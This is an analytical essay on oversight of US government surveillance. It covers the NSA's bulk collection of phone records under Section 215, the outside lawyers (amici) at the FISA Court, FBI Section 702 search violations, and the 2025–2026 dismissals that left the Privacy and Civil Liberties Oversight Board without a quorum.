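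Outsiders tried to work out what the senators meant. A writer for the International Business Times thought Section 215 was the most likely subject but wrote that it was "impossible to know". The ACLU, a civil liberties group, requested records on the government's interpretation of Section 215, but the Justice Department refused to release the interpretation. Though the warnings had led them to the right law, outsiders still did not know that the government was using it to collect nearly everybody's phone records.

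At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden directly asked Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then added "Not wittingly," as Vermont Public's *Clapper Apologizes for Answer on NSA's Data Collection* (2013) reported.

### Assurances that failed

Clapper's answer was false. In a letter to Feinstein dated 21 June, Clapper (2013) called it "clearly erroneous" and apologised. He said he had been thinking not of Section 215 but of Section 702, a provision aimed at foreigners abroad, under which the NSA collects the content of communications. This is possible, since he and Wyden had spent much of the previous year discussing Section 702. But Wyden had asked about any type of data, and said in a statement reproduced by Common Dreams (2013) that he had sent Clapper's office the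 question a day in advance. By Clapper's own account, his staff admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, so confusion on the day cannot explain why the public did not learn of it until Snowden's leak, twelve weeks after Clapper testified.

Officials had also misinformed the FISA Court, which could read secret material. The court had accepted the bulk collection partly because of the rule about suspicion, and it required regular reports on how the NSA applied that rule. From August 2006, the agency told the court that it automatically compared each day's new records with an "alert list" of phone numbers, and that every foreign number on the list had met the suspicion standard. In January 2009, after a briefing at the NSA, Justice Department lawyers realised that the claim about foreign numbers was wrong and told the court.

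Judge Reggie Walton found in an order of 2 March 2009 that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11 per cent, had met the standard (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). The NSA said that some of its staff had thought the rule applied only to records already in its archive. Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The agency also admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

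During five days in April 2008, 31 analysts also searched the phone records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The analysts did not realise they were searching this database. The NSA suspended their access, retrained them and changed its software, but two analysts later searched for another 280 unchecked numbers. Walton concluded that the agency had broken the rules so often that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively".

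The agency reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the phone records and found none that came from a full search on an unapproved number. Walton let the collection continue but required court approval for nearly every search for intelligence. The court lifted that restriction after six months. Mother Jones' *FISA Judge Reggie Walton Is Skeptical* (September 2013) discussed his ruling more than four years after he signed it.

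Walton let the programme continue because the government kept telling him it was vital to national security, though he had doubts about that too. The government's evidence included three preliminary FBI investigations that had begun with tips from the phone records, and he did not think merely opening an investigation proved much. Nearly five years later, PCLOB found that the programme had "shown minimal value". The board could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

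Most of PCLOB's members concluded that the programme was unlawful because Section 215 did not authorise it. Their reasons included the three difficulties that the government's memorandum had not addressed. They also thought that if every phone record in the country could be relevant to an investigation, the word "relevant" would not limit what the government could collect.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York unanimously agreed that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. It called the government's argument about relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted", according to The Intercept's *Appellate Court Rules NSA's Bulk Collection of Phone Records Illegal* (2015). The court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. It also declined to order an immediate halt because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, according to ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony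 Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the collection had been illegal and may also have violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches.

### Assurances that were true but misleading

All three branches oversaw the programme. FISA Court judges approved it repeatedly, and the Justice Department reported the problem with the alert list. The intelligence committees received a secret report in February 2011, according to the text of the Wyden and Udall amendment in emptywheel's *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011). But these checks were less independent than "oversight by three branches" is likely to suggest. The court depended on the NSA's description of its own computer system, which was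 wrong for more than two years. Many members of Congress voted to extend Section 215 without knowing how the government interpreted it.

The comparison with a grand jury subpoena also had some basis. In 2006 Congress had limited Section 215 to things the government could obtain with such a subpoena or another court order. But somebody who knew only the comparison would have badly underestimated the programme, because a subpoena does not normally require a company to hand over all its customers' records every day in case some become useful.

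After the leak, officials listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which surveillance had "contributed to a success story". The list covered two programmes, and only 12 of the cases involved Section 215, but people often repeated it as a claim that the phone records had stopped 54 terrorist plots. PCLOB examined all 12 and sorted them by what the phone records had contributed, counting some cases more than once.

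| What the phone records did | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped the FBI rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown terrorism suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
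| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

One of the best-known cases was a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and the FBI used the emails to find the plotter, Najibullah Zazi, in Colorado. The only concrete information the phone records added was a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

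The records arguably helped to identify only one suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a Somali immigrant in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego number had been in indirect contact with a number linked to the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI found that Moalin used the San Diego number, and it reopened an old investigation of him. A jury later convicted him and three other men of sending or conspiring to send $10,900 to support the group. PCLOB thought the FBI might well have found him anyway, because his number was already linked to other investigations.

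The Ninth Circuit upheld the four convictions in 2020, even though it found the phone records programme illegal. After reading the classified file, the judges concluded that the government had not needed the phone records to justify the wiretap that produced evidence for the trial. They wrote that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, the classified record did not support it. The judges' conclusion does not contradict PCLOB, since a tip can restart an investigation without providing the grounds for a wiretap. But it does make the programme's best example weaker than the public had reason to think.

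### Assurances that held up

Officials said after the leak that the NSA was not listening to Americans' calls under this programme, and PCLOB confirmed that the records contained no conversations. The board also found no sign that anybody had used the records to blackmail, harass or intimidate people. It attributed the 2006–2009 violations to the programme's size and technical complexity, and saw no evidence of bad faith.

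The finding about abuse is reassuring but limited. The FISA Court required the NSA to log searches of the main database. It did not require logs of what analysts did with the results of approved searches, which included everything in the separate store. Other NSA rules may have required such logs. If they did not, an analyst who looked up a former girlfriend in the separate store might have left little evidence for PCLOB to find.

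### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the programme could say that the NSA did not hide it from its overseers. The intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting phone records in bulk, more than a dozen FISA Court judges had approved it, and Congress had twice extended Section 215 while the programme was running. In December 2013 an ordinary federal judge in New York, William Pauley, also found it lawful after hearing both sides in open court.

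Two of PCLOB's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. Brand thought that the government's reading of Section 215 was at least reasonable, that officials of both parties had adopted it in good faith, and that the board should leave the legal question to the courts. She thought that declaring the programme unlawful would demoralise the people who ran it and could expose them to legal trouble. Officials also argued that the programme, like fire insurance, could be worth having even if nobody had yet needed it.

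The number of judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because the FISA Court judges had heard only the government's side. Pauley had heard both sides, but the 2015 ruling overturned his decision. Brand was right that courts could settle the question, but ordinary courts could examine the programme in public only after Snowden's leak had revealed it. The insurance argument is harder to dismiss, because rare disasters provide few chances to test a safeguard. PCLOB answered that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempted Christmas Day airliner bombing or the attempted Times Square bombing.

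The board members also disagreed less than their votes suggest. Brand supported immediate changes, including keeping the records for three years instead of five and following contacts for two steps instead of three, but she opposed shutting the programme down without an adequate replacement.

The public assurances look worse because the committees knew. *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee*, from the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that every member of the Senate intelligence committee knew the right answer to Wyden's question in March 2013. Clapper's answer could hardly have deceived them, but it deceived the public, and the committee let it stand.

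### What a dissenter bound to secrecy can do

Wyden's question was a clever attempt to get around the secrecy. If Clapper had refused to answer, or asked to answer in private, the public would have learned that there was something to hide. But Clapper answered no, and Wyden could not contradict him without revealing classified information.

Wyden could have revealed the programme in a speech on the Senate floor without risking prosecution. But the Senate could have punished him, and the agencies might have shared less with the committee afterwards. He could also have forced a committee vote under the Senate's procedure for publishing secrets, though he would have needed a majority to win it.

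The Federation of American Scientists suggested that the committee could have taken a more modest step by announcing that the hearing record contained errors and that nobody should rely on it. Reporters would probably have guessed which answer was wrong, which would have revealed part of the secret. But they would not have learned which data the NSA collected or how, and the public would have known not to trust the denial. However, a single dissenter could not have issued such a statement for the committee, and most of its members had shown no wish to correct the record.

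The amendment that Wyden and Udall proposed in 2011 would have spared dissenters this choice by making the law public while keeping intelligence methods secret. PCLOB later recommended much the same. Brand disagreed because she thought an intelligence programme could be legitimate without the public knowing its legal justification. The law and the method were also hard to separate under Section 215. If the government had announced that everybody's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations, people would have guessed that it was collecting them. For Brand, that would have been a reason to keep the interpretation secret. But Congress could not have had an honest public debate about extending Section 215 while the interpretation stayed secret.

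## Outside lawyers at the FISA Court and the release of its opinions

Congress responded to the phone records affair with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, which ended the NSA's bulk collection. The act also gave FISA Court judges a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances, called amici curiae (singular amicus), who can argue against the government. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every opinion from the court that contains a significant interpretation of the law, and to publish as much of it as possible.

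### Why a one-sided hearing is a weak check

Judges also hear only one side when the police apply for an ordinary search warrant. But if the search leads to a prosecution, the defendant's lawyer can challenge the warrant in open court, and the police know this when they apply. Most targets of foreign intelligence surveillance never learn about it, so no defense lawyer checks the application for mistakes.

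The surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, is the best-known example of what a judge can miss. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four FISA Court judges each approved an FBI application to monitor Page as a suspected Russian agent. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and that he had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. It had relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British spy, without telling the court that Steele's main source had later contradicted them. Before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency, and he later pleaded guilty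 to making a false statement. Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to open the investigation.

No amicus took part in the Page case. Chin, writing in the Yale Law Journal, rightly thought it raised new concerns about the court's one-sided proceedings, but an amicus might well have missed the errors too. Amici read what the government files, and the FBI had left out facts that weakened its applications. Horowitz's team found them by reviewing more than a million documents and interviewing over 100 people. An outside lawyer could at least have asked whether Page had ever helped a US agency, and the FBI would then have had to find out or lie.

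In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to expand the use of amici in sensitive cases, such as those involving political campaigns, religious groups or the press, but the bill never became law.

### What an amicus may see, and what happens after losing

The court named its first panel of five amici in November 2015. Under the act, a judge must appoint an amicus when a case presents a novel or significant interpretation of law, unless the judge finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. In any other case the judge "may" appoint one, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Each year, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publish the number of appointments, the names of the amici and the number of times a judge found an appointment inappropriate. Outsiders can therefore count the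 refusals, but not the cases in which a judge failed to notice that a question was new.

PCLOB had asked for a stronger role, in which the outside lawyer would take part in every proceeding in a case and read everything the government filed. The act guarantees neither, according to PCLOB's assessment, although the court can allow more under its own rules. In practice, the judge decides which papers are relevant to the outside lawyer's task.

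The rules on appeals favour the government. It can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review if the court rejects an application, but an amicus cannot appeal if the court approves one over their objections. The judge may choose to refer a legal question to the Court of Review. Even so, that court is more likely to review a mistake that hurts the government than one that helps it. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists giving amici a right of appeal as one option for Congress.

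An amicus who loses also cannot take the argument to the press, because the usual secrecy rules still apply. emptywheel (2018) noted that in one early case the court did not disclose the subject on which it had consulted an amicus or the result. What the public learns depends on the judge's written opinion and on what officials redact from it.

Those officials work for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). When it released one opinion, ODNI (2025) said it had consulted the Justice Department, the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center about what to black out. Agencies whose conduct a judge has criticised therefore advise on how much of the criticism to publish, much as the CIA did with the Senate's report on its prisons. ODNI said it also checked that no redaction hid a violation of law or spared anybody embarrassment.

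### What amici have changed

Judges use amici in only a small share of cases. The court made four appointments in 2015. It received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*. The opinions released since then show that amici took part in four matters decided between September 2024 and March 2025. Most applications concern a single target and raise no new legal question, so a low rate is not necessarily a problem, but some of the omissions are hard to defend. In 2017, Judge Rosemary Collyer approved that year's rules for searching Americans' communications without an amicus (emptywheel, 2017). *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a law review study of the first five years, found the record "mixed at best", with no amicus in several cases that seemed obviously novel.

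The number of appointments may also understate the effect of amici. Emptywheel reported that in 2017 the government withdrew three collection requests rather than face an amicus. If so, the prospect of opposition was enough to stop the requests, and no court opinion records that effect.

The government's clearest recent defeat came in January 2025, when a judge refused the FBI's request to use a secret surveillance technique. The court had appointed an amicus because the request raised novel questions. According to ODNI (2025), the judge found that the government had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the "facilities" (such as phone lines or accounts) the FBI wanted to monitor.

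A month later, again after hearing from amici, the court rejected part of a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking. ODNI (2025) called the grounds "narrow": the NSA's and CIA's rules did not make clear that information about an American must be necessary to a foreign intelligence purpose, not merely related to it. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved them in April. The government lost in both cases when amici took part, but that does not prove they changed the judge's mind in either.

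The outside lawyers, or amici, have had less effect in other cases. In 2024 the court asked amici whether the NSA could lawfully search its files to vet people travelling to the United States, even when it had no reason to suspect them. After both sides filed briefs, the judge upheld the NSA's procedures (ODNI, 2025).

### The 2024 changes

Congress rewrote some of these rules in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The law mainly concerned Section 702, which allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Once a year, the FISA Court reviews the categories of intelligence the government wants under Section 702 and the rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it, but it does not approve each target. This review covers far more people than any single wiretap, yet Collyer's 2017 ruling showed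 that it could go ahead with no one arguing against the government.

The 2024 law requires the judge to appoint an amicus in every Section 702 review, unless the judge finds that an appointment is inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. It also sets a 180-day deadline for the declassification review of significant opinions. Amici must keep to the issues the court specifies, and the court should, where practicable, choose people who know both intelligence collection and privacy law.

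The second limit makes sense because a lawyer who does not understand how the NSA collects email will waste the court's time. But most people who understand this learned it by working for the government, and a panel of former officials may share the assumptions it is supposed to question.

A critic might say that the limit on which issues the outside lawyers can address is more worrying in practice than in theory, because a judge can always ask a broader question but may not do so. The 2025 review shows the consequences when a judge doesn't.

 

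The government filed its papers for that review on 17 January 2025. Four days later the court appointed two amici, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, who had three weeks to write their brief because the law gives the court only about 60 days to rule. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) shows that the court asked them only about a new definition that let the agencies collect intelligence on drug trafficking. The amici accepted that, under the court's earlier rulings, the procedures complied with the Fourth Amendment. The opinion also discusses a series of serious failures at the FBI and the NSA, which the court had not asked the amici about.

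### What the opinions revealed about FBI searches

The government is not allowed to target Americans under Section 702, but it collects their messages whenever they communicate with a foreign target. Agents do not need a warrant to search the stored data for a particular American by name, phone number or email address. Officials call this a US-person query.

Much of what the public knows about the misuse of these searches comes from declassified opinions. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a reference article, reports that in March 2017 the FBI ran over 70,000 queries connected with people who needed access to its buildings, and it gives a later figure of 278,000 improper searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that agents once searched for 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*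 (2022) examined the FBI's deficiencies at length but still approved its procedures.

The FBI then made far fewer US-person queries. FEDagent's *FBI Use of FISA Database for U.S. Surveillance Drops while CIA's Rises* reports over 120,000 in 2022, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. The number rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, according to an FBI letter obtained by Nextgov/FCW (2026). Compliance also seemed to improve. Justice Department lawyers found that 4.2 per cent of the queries covered in the court's April 2024 opinion broke the rules, compared with 0.9 per cent (171 of 19,364) in the March 2025 opinion, though the rate in one field division was 11.6 per cent (46 of 396).

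But these figures cover only the searches that the FBI recorded as searches. One FBI system had a filter that let users pick a case, see a list of people who had communicated with its targets, and open those people's messages. Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024 and eventually concluded that each selection was itself a search. The FBI had not counted or audited these searches, and the department had no historical data to check whether they were proper. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. Nobody knows how many searches the FBI failed to count, so the fall to 5,518 may be partly due to undercounting.

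The opinion revealed other problems too. Because of a coding error in 2020, the FBI's system kept more than 72 million old emails, chats and other items past their deletion date, and staff opened 130,514 of them after that date. At the NSA, a change of reporting system raised the number of late notices about possible violations from 63 in one three-month period to 889 in the next. The judge demanded more information about these problems but approved the programme for another year.

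ODNI published the opinion after 178 days, just inside the new deadline. In its press release, ODNI reported the judge's view that FBI compliance seemed to be improving but did not mention the filter. Anyone who relied on the press release would have missed the main reason to doubt the improvement. The published opinion has many redactions, including two completely blacked-out pages on the monitoring of agency computer users, but enough text remains for outsiders to find the problem.

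The FISA Court judges the programme as a whole and has declined to require a warrant for each search of an American's communications. In February 2025 an ordinary federal court in New York disagreed, in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, whom the government had prosecuted for trying to support terrorists. It was the first court to find that such searches require a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the case is on appeal. One district judge's ruling does not show that the FISA Court is wrong. But unlike an amicus, Hasbajrami's defence lawyers could press the question for years and appeal when they lost.

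### The opinion of 17 March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the FISA Court renewed the Section 702 procedures for another year, in an opinion that is still secret. The New York Times and the Washington Post described parts of it in April. According to the Brennan Center's summary of their reporting, the FBI had been using another filtering tool like the one it had switched off, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools. If that is right, the official query counts for 2025 are incomplete as well.

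Agencies will not find evidence of abuse in searches they do not log, which also weakens a common defence of the programme. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote on 25 March that there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since the 2024 reforms. He may have been right, but the Justice Department did not deliver the March opinion to Congress until April.

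Ron Wyden, who had warned about the phone records in 2011, again knew something he could not explain. He told the Senate that the ruling had found "serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights", The Intercept (2026) reported. Wyden has campaigned for a warrant requirement for years, so he is not a neutral reader of the opinion. But Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, also asked the administration to publish it. Their letter, which Sen. Wyden's office released, gave officials 15 days so that senators could have the ruling available when they debated the law, but the administration missed the deadline.

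On 3 June, Wyden (2026) then left a classified description of the court's findings in the Senate's secure reading room, where his colleagues could read it but the public could not. He also sent every senator an open letter urging them to read the description. In the letter he added that a category of searches that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI had refused to explain why.

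The legal deadline for releasing the opinion passed on 13 September, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. The government would still have missed the deadline if the 180 days ran from the start of the declassification review instead of the date of the ruling. Cotton and Warner wrote around 1 May that the review was already under way, so the 180 days would have ended by the end of October at the latest. The law provides no penalty for lateness, and ODNI had been slow before, taking 227 days to release the court's September 2024 opinion.

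EPIC requested the March opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October. EPIC said it received no response and sued on 24 November. A lawsuit can lead to an opinion's release, and the ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse of Warrantless FISA Surveillance* describes an earlier opinion that the government released after the group sued. But courts are slow, and Congress may vote long before a judge rules.

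The administration's public arguments have been about the programme, which the White House wanted Congress to extend without changes. Its best argument for secrecy is the one ODNI gives for redacting other opinions, that details of targets and techniques would help adversaries avoid detection. That could justify heavy redactions in a ruling about search tools, but not easily the withholding of the whole document, because ODNI said the court's legal analysis in its 2025 releases was unclassified, and one of those releases discussed the FBI's earlier filter in some detail.

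The press reports show that somebody who knew about the opinion talked to journalists. The possible sources include officials at several agencies and, by then, people in Congress. No amicus is publicly known to have leaked anything from the court.

### Surveillance under a law that has expired

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress passed short extensions, the last for 45 days, and then let it lapse on 12 June. Masnick (2026), writing for Techdirt, blamed Donald Trump for trying to tie the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass.

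If a FISA Court order is in force when Section 702 expires, the government can keep collecting and searching under that order until it runs out. The March 2026 order, which can last up to a year, therefore allowed the surveillance to continue. EPIC calls the order "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive", and the government will not publish the opinion explaining it.

Congress had not renewed the law by late November. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Himes and Warner wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took office. According to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, one plan was to attach an extension to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably have insisted on reforms. If no renewal passes,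 the current order will expire by March 2027 and the court will have no statute under which to issue another.

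## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

PCLOB's members read material similar to what an amicus sees, but they write for the public under their own names, as they did in their report on phone records. An amicus argues in secret, so the public learns of the argument only through the judge's opinion. Congress gave PCLOB's members fixed terms so that they could criticise the government of the president who had appointed them. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed three of the four serving members, and the board has since had too few members to approve a report.

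### Five members and a quorum of three

Congress created the board in 2004 on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. At first it was part of the White House, and its members served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 White House officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first report to Congress, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest. Later that year Congress made the board an independent agency and deleted the statutory language saying that members served at the president's pleasure.

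The board has a full-time chair and four part-time members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same party. They serve staggered six-year terms and may stay for up to a year after a term ends, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The board needs a quorum of three to conduct its oversight business.

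The board's members and staff hold security clearances and can request documents from any executive agency. If officials refuse, the board can complain to the head of the agency. It cannot issue subpoenas, so it must ask the attorney general to subpoena private companies on its behalf. In 2015 Congress specified that the board has no right to information about covert action. Its remit is limited to counterterrorism, though it has reviewed whole surveillance programmes that also serve other purposes.

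### From classified draft to public text

The law requires the board to make its reports public as far as protecting classified information allows. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes how the staff most recently prepared one. They attended briefings by the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department, collected documents, and asked officials several rounds of questions. They then sent a full classified report to the White House, the agencies and Congress. For the shorter public version, they asked the agencies to declassify additional facts.

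In 2014, when most of what the public knew about Section 702 came from Snowden's leaks, the agencies declassified many facts at the board's request, and the board published the first comprehensive unclassified description of the programme. It explained how an analyst chooses a target, how the NSA gets messages from email companies and from the cables that carry internet traffic, and which agencies may search the results. The members stated that the classification review had not changed their analysis or recommendations.

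Sometimes the agencies release much less. In 2021 Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member, published a dissent from the board's report on XKEYSCORE, a tool that NSA analysts use to search intercepted internet traffic. He thought the board had not investigated the tool properly. The report itself was still classified, so the public could not check his objections against it.

The staff may also depend on the agencies for their computers. Stray links in the published 2026 report point to a PCLOB folder on a CIA network. If the staff kept their working files there, they were in much the same position as the Senate investigators whose files the CIA searched.

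No leak is publicly known to have come from the board. It has had few members and a small staff, so fewer people could have leaked secrets from it than from a congressional committee.

### The 2014 report

In July 2014 all five members agreed that the core of the Section 702 programme was lawful and valuable. Unlike the phone records programme, it collected the communications of particular foreigners (about 89,000 people in 2013), and Congress had plainly authorised this. The board also examined counterterrorism cases in which the agencies had used the programme. In about 30, Section 702 had revealed a previously unknown terrorist or plot, which the phone records had arguably done only once. In about 20 others, it had helped an investigation already under way.

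The members thought three other features of the programme brought it close to the limits of the Fourth Amendment: the unknown number of Americans' messages it collected, the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target, and searches of the stored data for information about Americans. David Medine, the chairman, and Patricia Wald, a retired judge, wanted the FISA Court to approve those searches in advance, but the other three members did not. The NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target in 2017, and Congress banned the practice in 2024.

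The board also concluded that the programme would be a "relatively poor vehicle" for repressing dissent or monitoring activists, because the government may not target Americans. It had seen no sign of such abuse. The FBI later admitted that it had improperly searched the stored data for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. Those searches weaken the board's prediction, because an agent can read an American's messages without making that person a target. They do not refute its 2014 finding, which covered only earlier conduct. The board had noticed that the FBI did not count its searches for Americans, so nobody could have known how large the risk was.

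### The 2023 report

By September 2023 the FBI's improper searches were public knowledge, and the board was split over what to do about them. All five members still thought the programme was valuable. The three Democrats (LeBlanc, Edward Felten and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin) recommended that Congress require the FISA Court's approval for searches for information about Americans, with exceptions such as emergencies. They cited the FBI's record of violations and thought the government had offered little evidence that most of the FBI's searches were useful, although the bureau had run nearly five million of them between 2019 and 2022.

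That total gives a misleading picture of what ordinary agents were doing. The FBI counted 3,171,012 of the searches in the first half of 2021. According to PCLOB, almost all of these came from several large batches run by a single user, who was looking for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat. A court probably could not have ruled on each of those searches, and the possible victims probably would have had no reason to want it to.

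The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, dissented. They argued that requiring court approval would cripple the part of the programme that connects foreign plots with people inside the United States. A search collects no new data, and it can quickly show whether a suspect's American contact is an accomplice, a victim or nobody of interest. The majority was more concerned that agents were reading Americans' private messages and that the FBI's own rules had not stopped them from doing so improperly.

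The House nearly sided with the majority in April 2024, when it rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The law Congress passed instead requires an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit it afterwards.

### How the board lost its quorum

The board had lacked a quorum several times before 2025. After Congress made it independent, it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012. It lacked a quorum again from early 2017 to October 2018, and for about seven months from the middle of 2021. These gaps occurred mostly because presidents and senators were slow to replace members who left.

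In 2025 the president created the gap himself by removing three members. On 21 January, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed LeBlanc and Felten and told them to resign within two days or be dismissed. Both refused and were dismissed. Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* notes that Trump had nominated both men during his first term. Franklin was also removed, which left Williams as the only member. LeBlanc and Felten sued in February, but Franklin did not join the lawsuit.

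The law does not say when a president may remove a member. In May 2025 Reggie Walton, the judge who had rebuked the NSA over phone records in 2009, ruled that the board's independence implied some protection from removal, and he ordered the government to reinstate both men. On 1 July an appeals court panel suspended his order (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The judges thought the government would probably win, because a president may remove officials of this rank at will unless Congress has clearly said otherwise.

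That October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and Trump had dismissed her without giving a cause. She lost six to three on 29 June 2026. The justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the members of some agencies from dismissal. Under the new general rule, the president must be able to remove principal officers who exercise executive power, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Supreme Court Decision May Cement Presidential Control Over the NLRB*.

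LeBlanc and Felten have a weaker case than Slaughter in one respect, because Congress expressly protected FTC commissioners from removal but never did the same for PCLOB's members. Their case is stronger in another respect, because the FTC can write rules and take companies to court, while PCLOB can only read, advise and publish. Its members can therefore argue that they hardly exercise executive power.

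Their case was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with them. But a victory would not by itself restore the quorum. Felten's term expired in January 2025, and the extra year he could have served ended in January 2026, so even if LeBlanc returned, he and Williams would be one member short.

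### The 2026 staff report

On 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, the board's staff published a third report on the programme. They concluded that it was still one of the country's most valuable sources of foreign intelligence and that the 2024 reforms seemed to be protecting Americans' privacy. By then the programme had about 350,000 targets, nearly four times as many as in 2013.

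The staff's most striking evidence of Section 702's value was its use in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that officials prepare for the president. Section 702 information from the NSA appeared in 59 per cent of the brief's articles in 2024 and 63 per cent in 2025. It also contributed to 24 per cent of the NSA's intelligence reports in each year. The staff described several successes, including the arrest of people planning an attack on a concert in Europe.

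These percentages show how widely officials use the programme, but not how much they would have missed without it. They include any article that used Section 702 information, even for a minor detail. The staff took most of their examples from summaries that intelligence officials had prepared for them or from the FBI's website. The 2026 report contains no test comparable to the one in the board's earlier report on phone records, which went through the government's best cases one by one and found most of them weaker than officials had suggested.

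The staff emphasised that the FBI's total number of searches for Americans fell by 87 per cent between 2023 and 2025. But all of that drop had happened by 2024, and the number rose in 2025.

| FBI searches of Section 702 data | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search terms for Americans | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Searches concerning political, media or religious figures or groups | 227 | 839 |
| Searches run in batches | 673 | 3,486 |
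| Searches solely for evidence of a crime | 114 | 1,081 |

The categories overlap, and the last figure for 2025 may count some searches more than once. Some of the increases also have innocent explanations. The law still allows searches for evidence of a crime when prosecutors must find material to disclose in a court case, and the FBI said it had more of that work in 2025. The FBI told the staff that it had not formally studied the increase in searches on politicians, journalists and religious figures, but thought that "significant operational need" and better training had contributed.

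The staff reported no known improper searches for evidence of a crime since the 2024 law. They cited a Justice Department report from March 2025, which is too early to cover most of the 1,081 searches counted for 2025.

The compliance figures look better. In the first year under the new law, Justice Department lawyers audited every search that the FBI had identified as a search for an American and found that 98.66 per cent followed the rules. This is stronger evidence than the older rates, which came from samples of FBI offices. But the lawyers could not check searches for Americans that the FBI had failed to identify.

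The staff could not check searches made with the filter that the FBI switched off in early 2025 and later turned back on after changing it to record each use. Agents had been using the filter since 2014. The staff thought the risk to privacy had probably been minimal, because the filter nearly always showed agents messages that their first search had already found. This suggests that the filter gave agents few extra messages, but the rules on searches are also meant to stop agents from singling out an American without a good reason, and the filter let them do that without giving one.

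The staff also worried that the FBI might now be searching too little. Justice Department officials suggested that paperwork, constant audits and fear of punishment were discouraging agents from searching, and that this could cause the FBI to miss a threat. They had also heard that some agents were reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. The staff treated this as a possible waste of time. It could also be a privacy problem, because an agent who reads an American's messages this way leaves no search to audit.

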